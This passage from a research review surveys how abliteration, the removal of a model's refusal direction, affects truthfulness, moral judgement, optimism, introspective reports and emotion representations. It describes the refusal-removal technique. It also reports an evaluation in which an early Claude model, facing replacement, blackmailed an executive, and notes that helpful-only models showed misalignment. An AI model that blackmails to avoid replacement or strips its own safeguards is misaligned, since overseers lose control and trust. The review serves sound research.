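Another forum post tested whether a low KL divergence protects truthfulness by comparing two edited versions of Qwen3.5 27B. The unedited model scored 58.4% on TruthfulQA. A popular ready-made version, whose publisher describes its method as crude, scored 51.3%. A version that the post's author had screened for low divergence on harmless prompts scored 52.2%. The author had expected screening to prevent most of the loss, but it prevented less than one point of the seven-point drop. The post tested only one edited model of each kind, so it can't show precisely how much screening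 helps, but the screened version still lost six points.

The measured divergence can also depend on the software that runs the model. Young measured values between 0.40 and 0.49 for five edited versions of Gemma 2 27B. Changing one software setting, with the same weights, lowered the values to between 0.07 and 0.11. Readers can therefore compare published figures only if they know the researchers ran their models in the same way.

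### Moral judgement and judgements of harm

Kabir and Tiganj also tested their models on ETHICS, a set of tests of moral judgement. On everyday moral questions, abliteration lowered Qwen's score from 72.3% to 68.1% and Llama's from 70.8% to 66.9%. Scores on the utilitarianism test fell by two to three points. On the virtue test, Qwen's score fell by less than one point and Llama's rose slightly. The other two tests are uninformative because the original models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

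The loss in Llama 3.1 8B is much smaller than the 15 points that Reblitz-Richardson found in the same model on a different moral test. Performance fell in both cases, but the size of the drop evidently depends on the edit or the questions.

After abliteration, Qwen's score on ToxiGen, which tests whether models recognise hateful statements, fell from 83.4% to 68.4%, while Llama's fell by only two points. Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to rate how far harmful requests violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse them, and how much practical help with harm they sought. The edited Llama's ratings stayed close to the original's, but the edited Qwen's became less accurate. So the edited Llama could still judge harm when asked, which the probes in edited models could not show by themselves. In Qwen, abliteration seems to have affected some judgements of harm as well as refusals.

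### Predictions about share prices

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for changes in judgement on a task that the original models never refused. Fafuła, an independent researcher, runs a simulated fund that follows the Warsaw Stock Exchange. In the experiment, a language model played the fund's research director. It read reports from simulated analysts and a debate about a company, then predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the coming period. It also stated its confidence, listed the main risks and criticised its decision in one sentence.

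Fafuła tested the original and edited versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B. The Hugging Face publisher huihui-ai produced both edited models. All four models received the same reports, debates and instructions, in Polish. Each model made five predictions for each of 60 companies in each of 18 weeks, which gives 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in total.

Share prices over a week or two are almost impossible to predict, so if one model predicts more rises than another from the same evidence, the difference probably reflects its inclination more than its skill. The table shows how the edited models differed from their originals.

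| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words of self-criticism | +1.39 | +1.00 |

The general rise in Polish shares during the experiment can't explain the gap, because both models in each pair were tested on the same market. The edited models were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. This optimism did not improve their investment choices. On large companies, the edited Gemma's choices did better than the original's in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as expected if it simply bet on rises more often.

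The opposite changes in confidence are less striking than they sound, because Gemma's average fell by less than one hundredth, though the share of its predictions with a stated confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. The edited Gemma's predictions were also no less consistent. When Fafuła repeated a question, all four models nearly always made the same prediction. Stated confidence can therefore change separately from consistency, and a user who relied on the stated figure would misjudge how consistent the model's predictions were.

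### How much 21,600 predictions can show

The 21,600 predictions are not independent, because all the companies share the same economic news and the same market in any one week, so a piece of good news could push hundreds of predictions in the same direction. Fafuła therefore treated each week, rather than each prediction, as independent. To see how much the result varied, Fafuła drew 18 weeks at random from the original 18, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference between the two models, and did this 5,000 times.

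This gave a 95% interval of 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma's rise in optimism and 5.0 to 9.7 points for Qwen's. If all the predictions had been independent, the margin of error would have been at most about 1.9 points either way. Gemma's interval is about twice as wide as that margin implies, but still far from zero.

The interval shows how much the result would vary for these particular models over different weeks, but not how much it would vary if someone edited Gemma again by another method or edited another model. The experiment has two observations on that question, one for each pair. If abliteration shifted optimism up or down at random, two pairs would move in the same direction half the time.

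Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data. The prediction that edited models would be more optimistic came true. Another was that they would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or lower, but almost no model ever did, so the data could not properly test this. After seeing the data, Fafuła tried a threshold of 0.60, and Gemma's result went against the prediction. The remaining prediction was that edited models would express less doubt in words. Fafuła had promised to fix the list of words in advance but wrote it afterwards, and so reports the result as exploratory. The result also depends on the list, since the edited Gemma expressed slightly more doubt than the original when Fafuła counted "although" and similar words as expressions of doubt.

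Fafuła discloses all these departures from the plan, along with a change in how the data were grouped that made the analysis more cautious. Only the optimism result is fully covered by the preregistration.

### Errors in published edited models

Two technical errors had produced false findings earlier in Fafuła's project. The pilot used quantised models, whose weights are rounded to save memory. Different programs had quantised the original and edited models, and the edited one also had other changes. The edited model seemed much less uncertain than the original, and when Fafuła asked each question five times, its predictions disagreed for 45% of questions. In the unquantised models, the figure was 5 to 9%, and the edited Gemma stated slightly less confidence than the original.

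The other error was in the main experiment. The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, which wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and replaced line breaks with visible codes. The original and edited models therefore received different text. Fafuła noticed this by comparing the number of tokens in each model's input, discarded the run and collected all 5,400 of the edited Gemma's predictions again with the correct template.

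A downloaded model includes its publisher's other choices as well as the edit, so comparing it with the original measures their combined effect. Llorente-Saguer's main test of harm probes left out the chat template, which removed that source of error, but the test did not control for any differences in how the publishers had prepared the weights.

### Would any edit have had these effects?

Changing a model's weights at random might also make it more optimistic or less truthful. A researcher could check this by making an edit of the same size that is unrelated to refusal and repeating the test. Fafuła reports no such control, so the experiment shows that the edited models differ from their originals, but not that removing refusal caused the difference.

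Other researchers have used controls of this kind. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of factual answers, reports that removing the direction of the correct word from a model's activations eliminated 99 of its 116 correct answers, while removing a random direction of equal length eliminated only three. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of refusal, used both a random direction and the direction of the model's average activation as controls.

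Removing a random direction is a fairly weak control because it barely changes the activations. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/4,096, or 0.02%, of an activation's squared length. The refusal direction may account for far more. A fairer control would remove a direction that accounts for as much of the activations as the refusal direction but separates two unrelated kinds of text, such as recipes and weather reports. Fafuła's experiment would need several such controls to show how often they raise optimism by seven points or more.

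General damage is a poor explanation for the TruthfulQA results even without that control. Damage should lower scores on many tests, but the edited models kept nearly all their ability on exams and arithmetic. Kabir and Tiganj also found that putting the refusal direction back into edited models largely restored their refusals, which suggests that the edit had left most of the surrounding mechanisms intact. General damage could still explain the share predictions. The edited models followed the instructions almost perfectly, but damage could shift a model's inclinations without making it less competent. The changes in confidence went in opposite directions, which might also happen if each edit disturbed its model arbitrarily.

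### Overlap with the refusal direction

If the direction for some trait, such as truth, caution or confidence, has a cosine of c with the refusal direction, abliteration lowers the reading along the trait's direction by c(h·r). This would explain opposite effects in different models, because c can be positive in one and negative in another. For example, if h·r is 2 on a question about shares, abliteration raises the confidence reading by 0.4 in a model where confidence and refusal have a cosine of −0.2, and lowers it by 0.1 in a model where the cosine is 0.05.

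For this to work, h·r must be well above zero on questions that the model answers. Fafuła argues that the edit had no refusals to remove, because the original models never refused the task. But h·r can be high enough to make a model more cautious without making it refuse. Investment tips also resemble the unqualified advice that models often decline to give, so they may raise h·r. Researchers could check this by measuring h·r in the original models while they make their predictions.

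The overlap might involve a tendency to decline more than a representation of truth. A model can decline because a request is harmful or because it doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding the direction for either kind of refusal generally made models refuse more. In Llama, each direction strongly increased refusals of both kinds of prompt. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a safety direction from Gemma also eliminated at least half of its refusals to answer questions with no determinate answer. A model less inclined to admit ignorance would invent a composer for a tune that has no composer.

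Evidence from questions about things that don't exist is mixed. Kabir and Tiganj found that the original Qwen wrongly accepted 60.8% of such things as real and the edited version 75.5%, which fits this account. But the edited Llama accepted 12.5%, fewer than the original's 16.0%, although it did worse on TruthfulQA. Gemma's results are also hard to reconcile with this account, because it lost many of its refusals of unanswerable questions in one study but did not give more false answers in the other.

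The angle between the truth and refusal directions would make a good test, but according to the July post, there was no known measurement of it. Without one, overlap is too flexible an explanation, since a positive cosine can account for any fall in truthfulness and a negative one for any rise. The explanation can still be tested, because it predicts that truthfulness should suffer most in models where the two directions are closest, and on questions where the original model's refusal reading is highest.

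### Models trained to comply with everything

Some developers make "helpful-only" models, which are trained to comply with every request, for instance to measure dangerous abilities that an ordinary model would refuse to demonstrate. A team from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and the Anthropic Fellows Program compared several of these models and included an abliterated version of Qwen3.5 35B in the comparison.

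The abliterated Qwen had several of the same problems as the trained models. It showed some signs of misalignment, meaning harmful aims or advice that nobody had asked for, and it supported users who expressed delusions. It also still helped with harmful requests when its system prompt told it to refuse them, whereas the abliterated Llama 2 of 2024 complied with such requests much less often when its default system prompt was in place.

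Qwen's answers on subjects that are politically sensitive in China show that fewer refusals need not mean more truthful answers. With reasoning switched on, the original model refused 21% of these questions and answered another 72.5% from the Chinese government's point of view. The abliterated version refused none and answered 96.5% from that point of view. Abliteration left in place the slant that training had given the model's answers.

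The team also trained three models to comply with harmful requests, and misalignment generally increased during training. Fine-tuning on the same amount of harmless data did not have this effect, so the content of the training mattered. The share experiment lacks this kind of control. When the team also trained the models to have a coherent, well-behaved character, most of the problems shrank, though the models still often supported delusions. A model can therefore lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned.

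OpenAI's researchers observed a similar side effect in a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model had a misalignment score of 7% before the paper's other fine-tuning experiments.

### A change in the assistant's character

Training could have these broad effects by changing the character a model presents to users. A model that sees many examples of an assistant helping with crimes may learn to behave like the sort of assistant that would do so, including on other subjects. Models fine-tuned on bad advice about one narrow topic can become malicious on unrelated ones, which is some evidence for this explanation. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers compared the models' internal features before and after such training. Several of the features that became more active related to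 misaligned personas, and the researchers found that these features helped cause the bad behaviour.

Abliteration might also make an assistant more agreeable and less careful. It would then be more optimistic about shares, less likely to contradict a popular belief and more likely to support a delusion. Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism about shares could be part of a general shift towards positivity or agreeableness.

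The comparison with training is limited, because abliteration gives the model no examples to learn from. It could change the assistant's character only if the refusal direction already encoded part of that character. This would be another case of overlap, here with a representation that influences many behaviours.

The evidence for such a broad change is weak. In preliminary experiments, Arditi and colleagues found that abliteration did not seem to change a model's personality in conversation. Kabir and Tiganj gave their models personality questionnaires and found moderate changes after abliteration, but the changes differed between Qwen and Llama. Two other results also fit poorly with a more agreeable character. The edited Llama was more sceptical than the original about things that don't exist, and the edited Gemma gave false answers at the same rate as before.

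Most of these results come from different models, edited in different ways, so they can't show whether the changes occur together. A better test would run the same set of edited models on the share task, TruthfulQA and conversations with deluded users. If a single change of character is responsible, the models that become most optimistic should also become the least truthful and the most willing to support delusions. If each effect comes from a separate overlap, a model could show one effect strongly and the others hardly at all.

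## Reports about internal states after abliteration

Abliteration can also change what a model reports about itself. Original models usually deny having thoughts or feelings when asked, while some edited models are more likely to claim them. Nobody can normally check either answer. Concept injection makes a check possible because researchers add a concept of their choice to the model's activations, so they know what an accurate report would be.

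### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Researchers first find a direction for a concept such as bread, for example by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average activations when each of 100 unrelated words replaces "bread". They then add this direction to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. In control trials, they ask the same question without adding anything.

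Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent something about the state, such as that it is unusual, instead of just putting the state into words. Adding a bread direction could make a model say "bread" without meeting this last criterion. A "yes" when the model is asked whether it detects an injected thought is more informative because it has no obvious connection to bread, though Lindsey regards the answer as only indirect evidence.

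Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. Refusal training might therefore hide some of this ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this idea with abliteration.

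### Gemma before and after the edit

The team worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. They told the model in the prompt that half the trials would contain an injected thought, and they used another language model to judge the replies. The table shows how often each version reported an injected thought.

| Version | With an injection | Without one | Detected and named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
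| Base model | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | not given |
| Original | 10.8% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Edited | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |

The base model reported a detection about as often with an injection as without one, so its answers did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. The abliterated model also reported detections often, but mostly when there was an injection. Abliteration had therefore not simply returned Gemma to its state before instruction training.

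The figures for the original and edited models come from injections at half the team's usual strength, because stronger ones made the edited model incoherent. At the usual strength, the original detected about 38% of injections with no false alarms, so the edited model tolerated less disturbance. Exam questions would not reveal this weakness. Incoherence can't explain the edited model's high detection rate, because the judge counted incoherent replies as failures to detect.

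The rise in correct naming is weaker evidence of better identification than it seems. When they claimed a detection, the original model named the right concept in 43% of trials and the edited model in 38%. The team also tested naming by starting the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. At the usual strength, the original then named the concept in about 58% of trials, far more often than it did unaided. A model that claims detections more often will therefore name more concepts correctly, even if it has become no better at identifying them.

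### Other models and another way to reduce denials

The team repeated the test with Ministral 8B, Yi 1.5 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B. It used a simpler edit and estimated detection from the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", so the results aren't directly comparable with the table. At the best setting for each model, abliteration increased the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by 14.6 points in OLMo, the smallest gain, and 58.2 points in Gemma, the largest. Averaged over settings at the weaker injection strength, the gain was 32.9 points in Gemma and negligible in OLMo.

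Picking the best of many settings favours lucky results, and each setting had only 10 control trials, so one false alarm would change the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points. But removing a random direction of matched size mostly left the measure unchanged or lowered it, so some of the effect seems specific to the refusal direction.

The team also fine-tuned five models on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. When the better answer affirmed having something like internal states and the worse one denied it, detection rose in all five models and false alarms stayed near zero. Rewarding an emotional tone instead produced many false alarms, and rewarding tentative wording had no effect. Like the abliteration results, this suggests that learning to deny internal states suppresses accurate reports, not just that the original models have too flat a style.

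Removing refusal could plausibly reduce these denials. Removing a safety direction from Gemma 2 9B also weakened its refusals of requests that treat it as a person, and a question about injected thoughts is that kind of request.

### The detection circuit

The team also traced how an injection leads the original Gemma to answer "yes". They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe what an MLP computes as a sum of features. The features involved form two stages.

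The later layers contain "gates", features that push the model towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and adding or subtracting a concept's direction makes them less active. The team tested about 200 of them. Resetting these gates to their control values during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Giving them their injection values in control trials made the model claim a detection up to 25.1% of the time.

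Earlier layers contain "evidence carriers", which respond to an injection and suppress the gates. Some carriers respond to many concepts and others only to particular ones. For example, a feature for geological terms becomes active when the team injects "granite". Removing all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled its activity for the six concepts tested. No small group of carriers was decisive, and the team had to reset about 441,000 of them to reduce detection from 38.6% to 13.8%.

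An injection therefore activates carriers, which suppress the gates that support the default "No". The refusal direction might simply add to that "No". Suppose the gates contribute 8 units towards "No" without an injection, 5 with a weak one and 2 with a strong one. The refusal direction adds 3, and the model answers "No" whenever the total is above 6. The totals are 11, 8 and 5, so the original model detects only the strong injection. After abliteration they are 8, 5 and 2, and the model detects both injections, although the circuit works as before.

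Two results suggest that the circuit survives in the edited Gemma. The main gate and two others still became less active as injections grew stronger, a pattern that was much weaker in the base model. The same MLP, about 70% of the way through the network, also remained the most important for detection. Replacing its output with the average from control trials reduced detection more than doing this at any other layer. In the base model, no single layer stood out.

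For the gate comparison, the team applied a transcoder trained on the instruction-tuned model to all three versions. It may describe the base model poorly, which would weaken the pattern there. The MLP experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a transcoder. Some evidence carriers were less closely related to detection in the edited model than in the original, so the edited model may also use signals that the original does not.

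This is still the clearest case of researchers tracing a learned mechanism in an edited model. Unlike the probes for harm, the MLP experiment shows that the edited Gemma still uses a particular component to produce its answers. Like refusal, the mechanism comes from post-training, so an edit can evidently remove one product of post-training and leave another working. In OLMo, reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

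### Better detection or more willingness to say yes?

A smoke alarm can catch more fires because it has a better sensor or because someone has lowered its threshold. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, defines sensitivity, d', and the criterion, c, as

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of injections the model detects, and F is its false-alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d' means the model separates injections from controls better, and a higher c means it needs more evidence before it answers "yes". A model that always answers "yes" has equal H and F, so its d' is zero.

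For the edited Gemma, z(63.8%) is 0.35 and z(7.3%) is −1.45, so d' is about 1.8. The original's d' is harder to calculate because it had no false alarms, and z(0%) is minus infinity. The true rate may still be above zero, and a common convention is to count half a false alarm instead of none, which would give a rate of 0.5% after 100 control trials and 0.1% after 500.

| Version | True false-alarm rate | d' | c |
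|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 7.3% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Original, if the rate is | 0.5% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Original, if the rate is | 0.1% | 1.9 | 2.2 |

On either assumption, the edited model was much more willing to say "yes". Whether it also became more sensitive depends on a few tenths of a percentage point in the original model's false-alarm rate. If that rate were about 0.12%, the two versions would be equally sensitive. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.12% would take roughly 2,600 control trials without a false alarm.

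More trials of the same kind would not be enough, because the control prompts differed only in their trial number, from 1 to 10. The team found that some numbers outside this range reliably made Gemma report a thought nobody had injected, such as apples for "Trial 30". The original model's false-alarm rate is therefore zero only for a narrow set of prompts.

The team's measure, detection rate minus false-alarm rate, also can't distinguish greater sensitivity from greater willingness to answer "Yes". If sensitivity (d') stayed at 1.85 and the criterion for answering "Yes" fell from 2.2 to 0.55, the measure would rise from about 11 points to 58. A better test would compare the original and edited models' probabilities of "Yes" across injection and control trials, since these can differ even when the model always answers "No".

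The theory is only an approximation for language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that attempts to change models' response bias mainly shifted the criterion, as the theory assumes, and that the criterion depended on the prompt as well as the model. The prompt can have a large effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied injections, although its activations contained signs of them. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

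Injections might also bias a model towards answering "yes" to any question. d' doesn't remove this bias, which would look like detection because it occurs only in injection trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recounts an earlier experiment in which injections had this effect on Mistral 22B, even when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3. The circuit is some evidence against such a simple explanation in Gemma. Asking the edited Gemma similar control questions during injections would test that explanation directly.

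Detection may also be rare in smaller models. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. Yet a probe in two of the models identified the altered runs with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model fine-tuned for the task answered almost perfectly. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated less confidence after an alteration. A model can thus contain information about an alteration, and even show traces of it in its output, when its direct answers are no better than chance.

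### A separate direction for denying feelings

*The Geometry of “As an AI, I Don’t Have Feelings”*, a community article published on Hugging Face in April 2026, described a search for a direction specific to models' denials of feelings. The experimenters ran each model twice on the same prompts, making it deny feelings in one run and avoid the denial in the other. They then compared the activations and projected out the difference.

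The article reports success in 4 of 16 models, including an already abliterated version of Qwen 2.5 72B. That model evidently still denied having feelings, so removing refusals of harmful requests doesn't necessarily remove denials of feelings. It needed a less extensive intervention than the unedited Qwen 72B, which might mean that refusals and denials overlap, but one pair of models isn't enough to show this.

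After the projection, the unedited Qwen 72B answered with gratitude to news of a cancer in remission and with sorrow to news of children trapped by a flood. It reported feeling neutral when asked to sort 500 records. The article treats the new answers as reports that the denial had suppressed, but people write about such events in the same way, so the model could have been describing the usual human reaction. When the experimenters also held the activations fixed along a direction that separates pleasant from unpleasant text, the reports stopped varying with the situation. This shows that the answers depended on how the model represented the situation, which would be true whether they were suppressed reports or descriptions of a human reaction.

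The experiment deserves little weight. The article hasn't been peer-reviewed, and the experimenters tested only one of the four successful models thoroughly. The article's counts are also inconsistent. It lists four successes, six models with no effect, four that collapsed, two whose answers no longer varied and two that had not denied feelings in the first place, for a total of 18.

### Why a changed report is not evidence of experience

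An abliterated model that claims to have experiences is not necessarily describing something it was previously prevented from reporting. The strongest evidence that it might be comes from a study by Berg and colleagues, which Šekrst discusses in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026). Suppressing features related to deception made models claim experience almost every time, and amplifying those features brought the denials back. This could mean that the denials are the deceptive answers. Šekrst suggests instead that the models draw on human self-descriptions in their training text, without representing this as pretence. If so, the effect of suppressing deception features would not be evidence about whether models have experiences.

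*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct problem for the gag view. The researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models, then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds. They also put most of these questions to 500 people.

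| Asked about | Original | Edited | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as robots | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Natural objects, such as the ocean | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | not given |

After abliteration, the models' ratings of their own minds more than doubled, and their ratings of the minds of natural objects nearly doubled. Belief in God and the supernatural also rose. Only the change in ratings for humans was not statistically significant. Removing a restriction on what a model says might let it reveal something about itself, but could not give it new information about the ocean. A general shift towards attributing minds to things explains all these increases, and it doesn't require any of the models to have experiences.

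The angle between the refusal direction and a direction for attributing minds may explain this. In Llama 3 8B, instruction training widened that angle from an average of 100° to 110°. The cosine of 110° is about −0.34, so by the overlap formula, removing the refusal direction would raise the reading for attributing minds whenever the refusal reading is positive.

In an earlier version of the work, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), the same researchers were more open to a link with self-knowledge. They noticed that the models rated themselves much as they rated chatbots, and took this as a possible sign of some self-referential processing. But a model can give similar ratings just by classifying itself as a chatbot, which it can learn to do from training text.

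Šekrst proposes two conditions that a self-report must meet before it counts as evidence for the state it describes. The word "I" must refer to the system that produces the report, and the report must depend on the state in question. Concept injection tests dependence much better than ordinary questions about feelings do, because researchers create the state and can check whether the answer changes with it. But this shows at most that the model can report a disturbance in its activations. When the team injected "garlic", Gemma claimed that it could practically smell the garlic. The experiment supports the mention of garlic but not the claim to smell it. Both Lindsey and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* caution against treating such results as evidence of subjective experience.

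The same reasoning applies to the original model's denials. Šekrst examined a small OLMo 2 model that denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurred about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the model's pre-training text, and between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in its fine-tuning examples. The model learned the denial from those examples and would have learned it whether or not it was true.

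## Emotion geometry in unedited models

Researchers can also study emotion concepts in a model without asking it anything about itself. They record its activations on text about one emotion and extract a direction called an emotion vector. These vectors form much the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several open-weight models, with similar vectors for emotions that people consider similar. This pattern is the emotion geometry, and researchers can compare it between an original and an edited model.

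### From stories to vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. They first had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in total. They told Claude never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym, so a story about fear had to convey it through, for example, actions or bodily sensations.

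The team then ran the stories back through Claude and recorded its activations about two-thirds of the way through the network. They averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is then

emotion vector = average activation for that emotion − average activation for all 171 emotions

Researchers find a refusal direction in much the same way, but here they compare each emotion with the whole set of emotions instead of with one opposite. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so differences in topic mostly cancel out.

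Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the average activations were (7, 5) for excitement, (7, 3) for calm, (1, 5) for anger and (1, 3) for sadness. The overall average is (4, 4), and subtracting it gives the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The vectors for excitement and calm have a cosine of 0.8, while those for excitement and anger have a cosine of −0.8. A table of these cosines for all pairs of emotions describes the geometry.

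The emotion vectors also picked up features unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions in which those activations varied most, and projected those directions out of every emotion vector. To check the vectors, they looked at which words each one made more likely. For the "desperate" vector, these included "urgent" and "bankrupt".

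### Principal components and human ratings

Patterns are hard to see in 171 vectors with thousands of numbers each, so the team used principal component analysis. The first component is the direction along which the vectors vary most. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, along which the vectors vary most.

In the example, the readings along the first number are 3, 3, −3 and −3, so their variance (the average of their squares) is 9. The variance is 1 along the second number and 5 along a line halfway between the two. The first component therefore lies along the first number and accounts for 90% of the total variance, and the second component accounts for the other 10%. The first component separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and the second separates activated emotions from subdued ones. The analysis uses no information about pleasantness,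 so researchers must work out afterwards what each component tracks.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude's components with human ratings from a 1977 survey, which covered 45 of the 171 emotions. The emotions' positions on the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant people rated them), and their positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how activated people rated them). Squaring these correlations, the first component accounts for about 66% of the variation in valence ratings, and the second for about 44% of the variation in arousal ratings.

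The two components account for only about 27% and 14% of the variance among Claude's vectors, so well over half lies in other directions. Some of it reflects finer groupings. When the team sorted the vectors into ten clusters, one contained joy and excitement, another sadness and grief, and a third anger and hostility.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this geometry particularly surprising. They expect a much simpler model of word meaning to show something similar, and they treat the result as a check that the vectors contain meaningful information about emotion.

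### Steering Claude's preferences

Steering provides evidence that the vectors also affect behaviour. The team listed 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer in every possible pair, presenting each pair in both orders. They used the answers to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

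Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher preference scores (correlation 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). To test whether the vectors influence preferences, the team added one vector at a time to the activations on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged.

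Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that Claude would otherwise choose half the time over an alternative would win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. The team tested 35 vectors this way, and the size and direction of their effects closely followed the earlier correlations (r = 0.85), which general disruption of the model would not produce.

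The experiment doesn't show how the vectors change the choice. The team added them to the description of an activity, so the "hostile" vector might make formatting a table look like part of something malicious. Claude could then reject it for the same reason it rejects fraud.

Steering changed behavior as well as stated preferences. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Moderate amounts of "anger" also increased blackmail, but with large amounts the model told the whole company about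 the affair, which destroyed its leverage. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

### The same axes in open-weight models

Outsiders can't extract vectors from Claude, so they have repeated the measurements on open-weight models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed the original method as closely as the published details allowed, using base Gemma 2 27B and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.72. With only 45 rated emotions, the 95% interval for that correlation is 0.54 to 0.85, which includes Claude's 0.81, so the difference between the models could be noise. A base model has had no assistant training, so it must have acquired this geometry in pre-training.

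Hollowell also tested the vectors on 47,274 documents from other sources. The passages that activated a vector most strongly generally suited its emotion, but the single token that activated it most was often irrelevant. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the".

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, studied two smaller instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. The highest correlation between the first component and valence was 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma-4. These figures are somewhat flattering, because they are the best of more than 30 layers, whereas Hollowell chose the layer in advance.

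The two models reached these peaks at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero for the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4, it peaked before the halfway point, and on the stories Apertus wrote, it was near zero again by layer 18 of 42. Measuring only two-thirds of the way through the network would probably have missed most of Gemma-4's valence axis on those stories.

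The arrangement of Gemma-4's vectors changed only gradually from layer to layer, even where the correlation collapsed. The model therefore probably still had the information about valence, which may have moved from the first component to others. A fall in this correlation is weak evidence that a model has lost this information unless the similarities between the vectors change too.

### Base and instruction-tuned models compared

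*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes to isolate the effect of instruction tuning. A comparison between a base Gemma model and Claude can't isolate that effect, because the two also differ in developer, size and training data. All six Gemma models read the same stories. The table gives the correlation of the first component with valence and of the second with arousal.

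| Gemma 2 model | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

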